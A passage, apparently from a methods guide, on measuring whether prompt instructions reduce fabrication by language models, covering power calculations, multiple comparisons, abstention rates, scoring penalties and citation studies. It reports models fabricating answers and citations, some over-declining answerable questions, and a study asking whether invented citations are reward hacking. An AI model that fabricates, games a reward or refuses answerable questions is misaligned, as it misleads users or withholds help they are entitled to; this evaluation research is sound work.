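Mixed-effects regression is worth the effort when a test includes repeated samples, clusters or several models. But Arawjo notes that the regression is hard to fit to small data sets. It also assumes that question effects are normally distributed, which is doubtful if, as Simhi and colleagues' results suggest, most questions produce wrong answers either nearly always or nearly never. For one instruction and one response per question, a paired interval and McNemar's test are enough.

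### How many questions a test needs

A tester can estimate the necessary number of questions in advance. The power of a test is the probability that it will give a significant result if the effect is real and has a stated size. For 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05, the number of questions is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² = 7.85 × V/δ².

V is the variance of the difference for one question, and δ is the reduction the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power.

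For a fall from 12% to 9%, δ is 0.03. With separate questions in each condition, V is 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.1875, and the formula gives about 1,635 questions per condition. If both conditions use the same questions and the outcomes differ on 7% of them, as in the invented data, V is 0.0691 and the formula gives about 600 questions. A slightly more accurate version gives about 610.

The number of questions a paired test needs depends heavily on how often the paired outcomes differ. If they differed on 15% of questions, the tester would need about 1,300. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of this rate, but it is safer to assume a higher rate than the pilot shows.

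The required number of questions also grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a reduction half as large takes about four times as many. The test with 400 questions was too small to detect a 3-point reduction reliably. If that is the true reduction, a repeat of the paired test would fail to reach significance about four times in ten, and an unpaired test of the same size would fail about seven times in ten.

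Real leaderboards have the same problem. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighboring models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. For four pairs, the test had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. After allowing for clustering by subject, the number rose to six. On another leaderboard, the formula for paired data required fewer questions than the formula for unpaired data, by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is for paired comparisons.

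More samples per question can also increase power. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the samples per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 to 7.5 percentage points.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

If the tester had recorded only the totals for the 400 questions, the p-value would have been about 0.17. That would not have shown that the instruction does not work, because the interval from −1.2 to 7.2 points includes zero but also reductions of up to about 7 points, which would matter to any user. Kotawala makes the same point about leaderboards, where a test too small to detect the observed gap does not show that two models are equal.

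A tester needs a narrow interval around zero to show that an instruction has practically no effect. The tester first decides which effects are too small to matter, for example anything below 1 percentage point in either direction. If the outcomes with and without the instruction differ on 7% of questions, an interval that extends 1 point on either side of the estimate takes about 2,700 questions. That interval fits within the limits only if the estimate is almost exactly zero, so the tester needs more questions to show this reliably.

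Small tests also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 28 differing outcomes among 400 questions, the exact McNemar test reaches significance only if the observed reduction is at least 3 points. If the true reduction is 1 point, most tests of this kind will miss it, and those that detect it will overestimate it by a factor of about three or more. Readers who see only the significant results will think the instruction works much better than it does.

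### When fabrication is rare

Low rates are harder to compare. If n independent responses contain no fabrication, the upper limit for the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as it was for a single question. For large n, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand responses without fabrication give an upper limit of 0.3%, and claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

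Those responses must be independent. If the tester asks 300 questions ten times each, the 3,000 clean responses do not support a limit of 0.1% for new questions. If the model behaves like the split model described earlier, they count as only 300 independent cases, and the limit is 1%.

Detecting a halving takes far more data when the baseline rate is low. For 80% power, the formula gives about 47,000 responses per condition to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%, but only about 350 to distinguish 12% from 6%. For small rates, the number needed per condition is roughly 47 divided by the baseline rate, which is enough to expect about 47 fabrications at baseline and half as many with the instruction. Precision depends mostly on the number of fabrications, since clean responses add little.

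Pairing results by question may not help much here. If rare fabrications mostly arise from random sampling, they will seldom occur on the same question under both conditions, so pairing will cancel little noise. It remains useful if the same few questions cause most of the fabrications.

Even an instruction that removes every fabrication can fail to produce a significant result. If the baseline yields five fabrications and the instruction yields none, the exact McNemar p-value is 0.0625. If the baseline yields six, the p-value falls to 0.031.

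### The best of ten useless instructions

People who write prompts usually try several. Suppose a tester compares ten instructions with the baseline on the 400 questions, and none of them has any effect. If each instruction's outcomes differ from the baseline's on 7% of questions, each measured reduction has a standard error of 1.32 percentage points. Some reductions will be positive and some negative, and the tester will pick the instruction with the largest one.

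The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If each instruction had its own baseline run, the best of the ten would therefore seem to lower fabrication by about 2 points, from 12% to 10%. Usually all ten share one baseline run, and if its fabrication rate is too high by chance, every instruction looks better by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect which instruction comes out best, so the average apparent gain is smaller, about 1.4 points if each run is equally noisy. With 40 questions instead of 400, that gain would be about 4.6 points.

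Testing more instructions raises the chance of a false discovery. If ten useless instructions are tested independently at a threshold of 0.05, the probability that at least one appears to have a significant effect in either direction is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Effects that reach significance also tend to be overestimated, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much choosing the best-scoring prompt inflates its score. A model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and a program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of questions. When the program reused the same 16 questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the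 first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. The study measured accuracy, not fabrication, but choosing the lowest of several noisy fabrication rates creates the same bias.

The most direct remedy is to choose the instruction on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends this for researchers who use models to label text. If the chosen instruction has no real effect, its average reduction on fresh questions will be zero. The tester also has to run the baseline on the fresh questions, since they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The fresh set therefore has to be large enough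 to detect a reduction of the size being tested.

When no fresh questions are available, the tester can correct the p-values for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by that number. If the instruction with the p-value of 0.036 was the best of ten, the corrected value is 0.36, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine, and so on, without letting a later value fall below an earlier one. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results declared significant. It suits a tester who is screening many instructions and will test the promising ones again.

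Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine models, which form 36 pairs, on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, although a simple calculation for each one alone gives a p-value below 0.05. Chandrahas had only overall scores and so could not run a paired analysis, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

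Correcting for multiple comparisons changes the p-value but not the estimate. The best of ten instructions still appears to reduce fabrication by more than it does, even if its corrected p-value is below 0.05. Fixing the estimate requires fresh data or a statistical adjustment that shrinks it. Stricter checks also don't necessarily lead to better instructions. Hu and Tang tried a rule that accepted a rewrite only if it also did better on the other half of the questions, and over whole runs it worked no better than accepting every apparent improvement.

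Corrections must also count every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. Trying ten instructions at two temperatures with three definitions of fabrication gives 60 comparisons. Stopping early also makes false positives more likely. If the tester checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, an instruction with no effect will seem to help or harm about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

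Pre-registration guards against both. Before collecting data, the tester publishes or deposits a dated plan that states the exact instruction, the questions, the number of samples, the rule for counting a fabrication, the main comparison and when the test will stop. The tester can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results were planned. Hu and Tang pre-registered a study after a round of exploratory runs. It confirmed that scores on small, reused question sets are inflated, but supported their other hypotheses only in part or not at all.

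## Fewer fabrications or fewer answers

An instruction can produce a statistically significant drop in fabrications mainly by making the model answer fewer questions. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never fabricates, so testers need to count abstentions separately. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and skips those it isn't confident about.

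In an invented example, a tester asks 1,000 questions with and without an added instruction. For simplicity, every wrong answer is a fabrication.

| | Baseline | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 520 |
| Fabricated | 380 | 230 |
| Abstained | 20 | 250 |
| Fabrications over all questions | 38.0% | 23.0% |
| Fabrications over answered questions | 38.8% | 30.7% |
| Fabrications over questions not answered correctly | 95.0% | 47.9% |

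The same instruction lowers the rate by 15, 8 or 47 percentage points, depending on how the tester treats abstentions.

### Three denominators

If a model gives C correct answers, F fabrications and A abstentions, its fabrication rate is F/(C + F + A) across all questions, F/(C + F) across the questions it answers, and F/(F + A) across the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

The fabrication rate used so far is the rate over all questions, with abstentions counted as clean responses. It measures how often a user will encounter a fabrication. It falls whenever an abstention replaces a fabrication, even if the model abstains regardless of whether it would have answered correctly.

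The fabrication rate over answered questions shows how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. Blind abstention leaves this rate unchanged on average. The rate can even rise while the number of fabrications falls. If an instruction turned 300 correct answers and 80 fabrications into abstentions, the model would fabricate 300 times instead of 380, but the fabricated share of its answers would rise from about 39% to 50%.

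The rate over questions not answered correctly shows how often the model invents something when it doesn't give the right answer, but the instruction changes which questions are in the denominator. In the example, the denominator grows from 400 to 480 because the model loses 80 correct answers. If the remaining 230 fabrications all come from the original 400 questions, the rate on those questions is 57.5%, and the further drop to 47.9% comes entirely from refusing questions that the model had answered correctly. If the model instead turned 100 of its 250 abstentions into correct answers, the rate would rise to 60.5% with no additional fabrications.

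Results from two OpenAI models show how much the choice matters. When Kalai and colleagues gave them the SimpleQA questions without further instructions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. The wrong answers include ordinary errors as well as fabrications.

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
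|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Answered questions | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

GPT-5-mini does better on all three, but the middle row shows that more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first.

### Compared with abstaining at random

A model can produce fewer fabrications by answering fewer questions overall or by abstaining on the questions where it would have fabricated. To distinguish the two, a tester can compare the model's number of fabrications with the number expected if it had abstained on the same number of questions at random.

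In the invented example, the model answers 980 questions at baseline and 750 with the instruction. If it had dropped 230 answers at random, it would have kept 750/980 of its 380 fabrications, or about 291. It actually produced 230 fabrications. Answering fewer questions accounts for about 89 of the 150 fabrications avoided, and choosing well when to abstain accounts for the other 61. With random dropping, the count would rarely differ from 291 by more than about 13, so chance does not explain the 61.

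Correct answers give the same result from the other side. Random abstention would have left about 459, and the model kept 520.

This calculation assumes that the instruction only turns answers into abstentions. The instruction might also turn some fabrications into correct answers, for instance by making the model reason longer, and the totals cannot show this. A tester who records the result for each question with and without the instruction can count how many responses moved between each pair of outcomes and see which answers became abstentions.

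GPT-5-mini answered 98.5% of the SimpleQA questions with the note described earlier, which encouraged it to guess, and only 36.8% without the note. Wrong answers were 76.7% of all questions with the note and 20.8% without it. If the model had simply abstained at random until it answered only 36.8% of the questions, wrong answers would have fallen to 28.7%. So of the 56-point difference in wrong answers, about 48 points came from answering fewer questions and 8 from choosing well which ones to answer.

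Random abstention would have cut correct answers from 21.8% to 8.1%, whereas the model's choice of when to abstain reduced them only to 16.0%.

A test containing only questions the model should decline cannot detect lost answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes such a test, with 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark and no supporting evidence. GPT-4o-mini answered all 100 at baseline, which the researchers counted as hallucination, and abstained on all 100 when they added an instruction. An instruction to refuse everything would have earned the same perfect score. The test also needs questions with known answers, preferably in about the proportion that users would ask them.

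### The price of a wrong answer

The instruction produces 150 fewer fabrications but also 80 fewer correct answers, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a fabrication does. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a fabrication −L, the baseline scores 600 − 380L and the instruction scores 520 − 230L. The two are equal when 150L = 80, so the instruction scores higher if a fabrication does more than about 0.53 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

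| Penalty L | Baseline | With the instruction | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 520 | 0 |
| 0.53 | 397 | 397 | 0 |
| 1 | 220 | 290 | 0 |
| 3 | −540 | −170 | 0 |

When L exceeds 520/230, or about 2.3, the instruction still beats the baseline, but refusing every question beats both. Abstaining at random is never the best policy. It improves on the baseline only when L exceeds 600/380, or about 1.6, because above that point the average baseline answer does more harm than good.

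A penalty implies a threshold for answering. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − L(1 − p), which is positive when

p > L/(1 + L).

This threshold, t, is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. At the break-even penalty of 0.53, t is about 0.35, which is also the share of correct answers among those the model stopped giving (80 out of 230). The instruction raises the score when those answers would, on average, have lowered it.

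The same rule can take other forms. Kalai and colleagues award 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for an error, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and an error loses 0.85. All of these forms give a model the same incentive to abstain. That paper points out that none of them ensures that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

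### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Testers have long penalized errors, but they usually apply the penalties to a model's answers afterwards, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues put the scoring rule in the prompt, an approach they call an "open rubric". In February 2026 they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at default settings. (The paper names GPT-5, but the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2.) In one condition the models received only the question. In others, the researchers added a note in which they told the models to abstain if their chance of being correct was below 50%, 75% or 90%, and said that abstaining would earn that percentage of the credit for a correct answer. At a threshold of 0, they told the models never to abstain. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

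The researchers combined each of these conditions with a consistency check. The model answered each question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The results without the check are averages over the same two answers.

The check's effect when the models received only the question can be calculated from the published scores. At a penalty of 0, the score is the share of correct answers. At a penalty of 1, it is that share minus the share of wrong answers, so the difference between the two scores is the error rate. Rounding may shift the figures below by about a point.

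| | Correct / wrong / abstained, question alone (%) | The same with the check (%) | Wrong if abstaining at random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 | 26 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 | 24 |

The check beat random abstention in every model, though only by about 4 points in Opus 4.5, which already abstained on a third of the questions. Every model also lost correct answers. The check becomes worthwhile at a penalty between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the model.

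The scores at a penalty of 1 separate the effect of the note from that of the check.

| | Neither | Note only | Check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

On average, the note alone raised the score by about 0.11, the check alone by about 0.15, and the two together by about 0.18. The combined gain is smaller than the sum, probably because both prevent some of the same wrong answers. For Grok 4, the note, which is only a sentence in the prompt, raised the score as much as the check, which needs a second answer and a comparison. For Gemini 3 Pro, the note raised the score only a third as much as the check did.

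A score doesn't show how many wrong answers the note removed, but it limits how many can remain if we assume that a model gives no more correct answers when it may abstain than when the note tells it always to guess. Grok 4 answered 49% correctly when told to guess, so a score of 0.22 means that it answered at most 27% of all questions wrongly, compared with 47% when it received the question alone. The limit is 32% for GPT-5, down from 44%, and 25% for Gemini 3 Pro, down from 28%. For Opus 4.5 the limit is 32%, slightly above its 30% error rate without the note, so the score doesn't show whether its errors fell.

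With one exception, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but still not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although the model was instructed in the note to answer only if it was at least 75% likely to be right. The check does better, at least for Gemini 3 Pro, whose checked answers to the question alone score about 0.34 when rescored at a penalty of 3.

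Kalai and colleagues conclude that a developer competing on accuracy would reject the check, because it lowered accuracy when the models received the question alone, for example from 71% to 61% in Gemini 3 Pro. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where Gemini's accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. But at zero, the researchers changed the procedure so that if the two answers disagreed, the program had the model pick the better one instead of abstaining. Part of the reversal therefore comes from this change.

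### The number or the wording

Kalai and colleagues' note both mentions abstention as an option and states how sure the model must be. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 500 short factual questions, with or without the note and with or without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention rates.

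| | No note | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

These models abstained slightly less often as the threshold rose, whereas a model that followed the threshold would have abstained more often. The extra line, which contains no number, raised abstention by about 70 points at each threshold. An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for a further increase, but the rates of four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, also changed by no more than 3.4 points as the threshold rose.

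Other wordings also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A plain request to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%. A tester who compared only the note with and without the extra line would see abstention rise from 20% to 91% and might conclude that the models had started to weigh the stakes.

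Model size may explain part of the difference from Kalai and colleagues' results, since the frontier models did respond to the threshold. But other experiments with stated stakes also found weak or erratic responses. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering almost every question even as the penalty rose to levels where they should have abstained on most of them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o instead declined too often. The model was given four-option questions and told to ask another model for help if its confidence was below a threshold. According to Moon, it declined to answer 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following the rule should almost never have declined.

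A few informal trials can suggest that offering "I don't know" as an answer reduces fabrication, but not how many correct answers are lost. A commenter on an online forum asked several OpenAI models which episode of the sitcom *Gilligan's Island* was about mind reading, and all but one made something up. When the commenter added an instruction to report "I don't know" if the model did not know of such an episode, nearly all of them did. To check that the instruction did not simply cause refusals, the commenter tried it with a question about another series, *Babylon 5*, and the model answered correctly.

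Such a sharp change across several models is decent evidence that the sentence matters for this question. The check for lost answers is much weaker. It consisted of one trial with no refusal, for which the formula for zero events gives an upper limit of 95% on the refusal rate. The mind-reading episode also exists, and the person who devised the question replied that models could sometimes name it when asked to list the episodes. "I don't know" therefore prevented a fabrication in a case where a better prompt might have produced the answer.

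### AA-Omniscience

The rate over questions not answered correctly has become prominent through a public leaderboard. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. It defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The company also publishes accuracy and a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones but not refusals. A model scores zero when it gives as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the implied threshold is 50%.

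At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The page gives two of the three measures for each model, and the third can be calculated from them if partial answers add nothing to the net score. For example, the share of correct answers is (n + h)/(1 + h), where n is the net score and h is the hallucination rate, both as fractions.

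| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | about 5% | about 22% |
| Partial or not attempted | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 69% means that when it didn't answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. It answered only about 22% of all questions wrongly, and about 24% of those it attempted. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54 of the credit for a correct one, and Fable 5.1 is better if the penalty is smaller.

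A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. The lowest rate, 4%, belonged to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score was outside the top three and so at most 46, which means it answered no more than about 48% of the questions correctly. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%, but it was nowhere near the top for accuracy.

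According to Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, Artificial Analysis's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to the share of non-correct responses that are not hallucinations.

Progress over time is harder to judge from the leaderboard because the set of questions has changed. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead then to its low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. The best score is now 54, but version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

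### The answers that are lost

The main objection to instructions that encourage abstention is that users lose useful answers, and the experiments support it. Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions correctly when given only the question, and 46% when told always to guess. It abstained on 33% when given only the question, so if its other answers stayed the same, it guessed correctly on more than a quarter of the questions it had declined. The same calculation gives only about 9% for GPT-5-mini.

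In Moon's experiment, the loss was larger than necessary. With the added instruction and a threshold of 0.5, the models answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon then took the answers the models gave when told never to abstain, had each model estimate the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted the estimates using questions with known answers, and kept the answers with adjusted estimates above 50%. This method kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were right. Correct answers minus wrong ones came to about 18 per 100 questions, compared with 5 for the instruction. The models therefore had useful information about which answers to trust, but they used it poorly when prompted with the instruction. However, the method needs graded examples, and it did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75 when those examples came from a different set of questions.

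Some testers instead encourage models to guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a version of the test with a corrected answer key, adds a prompt that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty. This makes sense for measuring how much a model knows, since abstaining would hide any knowledge it has, but it gives little information about how often the model would mislead someone who needs the answer.

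The usual reply is that how much a lost answer matters depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues note that a fabricated expansion of an acronym does less damage than a fabricated capacity limit for an elevator. In the hypothetical example from the beginning of this section, suppose a correct reference saves a researcher 10 minutes and a fabricated one wastes 20. Over 1,000 questions, the researcher would lose a net 1,600 minutes with the baseline and save a net 600 with the instruction. Somebody collecting ideas for a pub quiz might also save 10 minutes with each correct answer but need only 2 to discard a fabricated one. That person would save a net 5,240 minutes with the baseline and only 4,740 with the instruction.

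Abstentions may also inconvenience the user, for instance by making them ask a colleague instead. If a correct answer counts as a gain of 1 and an abstention as a loss of 0.2, the instruction is worth using only when a fabrication counts as a loss of more than 0.84, up from 0.53 when abstentions count as zero.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model usually has to infer the stakes from the question. Developers don't specify one either. In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say by how much. Benchmarks can even reverse the order. On the 10-point scale of WildBench, which grades responses to real user requests, a reply that fails to help the user may get 3 or 4, while a fair response with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

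A tester can report the three counts for each condition and let readers apply their own penalties. The researcher and the quiz writer can each use "600, 380, 20" and "520, 230, 250" to work out whether the instruction suits them, which they couldn't do if they were told only that "fabrication fell by 39%".

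## Whether the instruction caused the change, and where else it holds

Suppose a model fabricates less often with an added instruction, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and the model loses few correct answers. A tester may then write that "telling models to be careful reduces fabrication". That sentence makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
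|---|---|
| This exact prompt lowered the rate in this test | The same model and questions, with and without the added words |
| The meaning of the words lowered the rate | A control prompt that changes the length or format of responses in the same way but doesn't ask for care |
| The effect holds more widely | Other wordings, questions and models |

The claim about the exact prompt is the easiest to support, because a tester can ask a model the same question with and without the instruction, each time in a fresh conversation. If nothing else changes between the runs, only the prompt and the random draws differ. But a company may update a commercial model without notice, so alternating the two conditions is safer than running the baseline on Monday and the instruction on Friday.

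A claim that the instruction's meaning caused the change needs a control. An instruction to be careful may lower the share of responses with a fabrication only because it makes responses shorter. If so, a request for short answers that doesn't mention care would have the same effect.

### Fabricated citations under four prompts

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a control of this kind to study invented references. The test has 900 questions, 300 each on US federal court decisions, medical research and other academic literature. In each subject, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 have no correct citation because the work does not exist. To check the last group, Naboulsi searched publication and court databases and rejected any invented title that resembled a real one.

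The main experiment used twelve checkpoints (saved versions) of open-weights models. The three series were Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Both Tülu series were built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Each series included a base model and a checkpoint from each of three successive stages of post-training. Every checkpoint answered every question once under each of four prompts at temperature 0, giving 43,200 responses.

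| Prompt | Text after the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | None |
| Citations | A request for at least two academic citations in a standard format |
| Uncertainty | A request to admit uncertainty about whether a source exists instead of guessing |
| Length | A request for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs |

A response counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as clean if it cited nothing. The analysis left out 355 responses because nobody could confirm or rule out any of their citations. Naboulsi pre-registered the hypotheses and the statistical model before querying the models.

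Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate of the post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. (These are averages from the fitted regression. The raw rates are 39.5% and 68.9%.) In the base models, the same request lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing anything. Base models have no training in following instructions, and they rarely cite. Across all four prompts, the OLMo base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76% for the finished chat version.

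Each checkpoint had the same weights under all four prompts, so the added words caused the rise in this test. Naboulsi wanted to know whether invented citations are a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for quality, such as the presence of sources, at the expense of quality. This experiment cannot show whether they are, because it did not change the reward during training. Post-trained models may instead be better at doing what users ask, and a model that tries to supply two citations without being able to look them up will invent some.

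### How much of the rise came from length

Longer answers have room for more citations, so a request for citations might raise the fabrication rate just by making models write more. The length prompt tests this. The table gives the post-trained models' rates, weighted slightly differently from the rates above. It has two rows because Naboulsi later re-judged many of the citations that an automatic check had accepted as real.

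| | Neutral | Length | Citations | Citations minus length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After re-judging | 34.3% | 45.5% | 73.8% | 28.4 points (interval 25.6 to 31.1) |
| Before re-judging | 31.8% | 44.7% | 57.3% | 12.6 points (interval 10.8 to 14.5) |

With either set of labels, asking for citations raised the rate much more than asking for a longer answer did. Asking for a longer answer still raised it by 11 points after re-judging, which is more than a quarter of the full rise, and by 13 points before re-judging, which is half of it.

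Responses to a request for three paragraphs may differ in length from those with two citations. If the three-paragraph responses are longer, the comparison understates the effect of asking for citations, and if they are shorter, the comparison overstates it. A tester can check this by measuring and reporting the average response length under each prompt.

Unlike the length prompt, the citation prompt also sets a minimum of two citations and specifies their format. A standard format makes citations easier for a program to find, so the program could miss more of the loosely worded references in the other conditions. If there is only one relevant work, a model that cites it correctly may still have to invent a second to meet the minimum. Testing one prompt that asks for one citation and another that asks for sources in any format would show how much each feature contributes.

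A rough calculation suggests that the larger number of citations under the citation prompt could account for much of the rise in responses with a fabrication. Across all twelve checkpoints, responses with citations averaged 1.4 citations under the length prompt and 2.2 under the citation prompt. About 53% of these responses included a fabrication under the length prompt, and about 78% did under the citation prompt. If every citation had the same independent chance of being fabricated, the additional citations alone would raise the share from 53% to about 70%.

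Whether to remove this part of the effect depends on what the tester wants to know. The prompt caused the extra citations, so they belong in an estimate of how often users will encounter an invented source. A tester who wants to know whether each citation became less reliable should compare the claim rates instead.

Under the pre-registered plan, Naboulsi would conclude that the request for citations had an effect beyond that of length if the rate was at least 5 points higher under the citation prompt than under the length prompt. The plan did not cover a higher rate under the length prompt, which became a problem when an exploratory trial on Anthropic's Claude Haiku suggested that result. Relative to the neutral prompt, the odds ratio was 6.25 for the length prompt and 2.79 for the citation prompt.

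Naboulsi's first draft of an additional rule would have upheld the main claim whatever the comparison showed. Reviewers caught this, and the final version counted a difference of 5 points or more in favor of the length prompt as evidence against the claim. It also specified how to calculate the difference, because the Haiku data gave 2 points with one method and 7 with another. The open models then produced the result Naboulsi had originally expected, so the rule was never needed, but it still made the test stricter because the result could have counted against the claim.

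### Permission to be unsure

Of the four prompts, the uncertainty prompt is the closest to an instruction against fabrication. It instructs the model to say plainly if it isn't certain that a source exists, and includes the words "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation". The table gives the raw rates from the study's appendix for all twelve checkpoints together. The average is a simple mean of the three rows above it.

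| | Neutral | Citations | Uncertainty | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Rarely cited works | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Nonexistent works | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |
| Average fabrication rate | 33.5% | 52.2% | 11.2% | 37.4% |
| Responses with any citation | 67.7% | 66.6% | 31.9% | 70.2% |

The uncertainty prompt lowered the average fabrication rate by about 22 percentage points, or two thirds. These figures include the base models, which produced a quarter of the responses. The rate for the post-trained models was at most about 15% under this prompt, even if the base models fabricated nothing, compared with 39.5% under the neutral prompt.

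Most of the reduction came from the models citing less often. If they had left out citations at random until only 31.9% of responses contained one, the fabrication rate would have fallen to about 15.8%, which accounts for about 18 of the 22 points. The models also seem to have been somewhat more likely to leave out citations that would have been false, which would account for the other 4 or 5 points.

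The reduction was also largest for nonexistent works, where it was most needed, at 41 points compared with 5 for well-known works. But the table does not show how many correct citations the models stopped giving. A response without a citation counts as clean whether it admits uncertainty or confidently states an invented fact, so the test could miss a model that still invents facts but no longer cites a source for them.

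The table also shows that the comparison with the length prompt depends on the questions. The rate under the citation prompt was 31 points higher than under the length prompt for well-known works, but 7 points lower for nonexistent works. The base models nearly stopped citing when asked for citations, which lowers the figures in the second column and may explain some of this reversal. Naboulsi reports the reversal but draws no conclusion from it.

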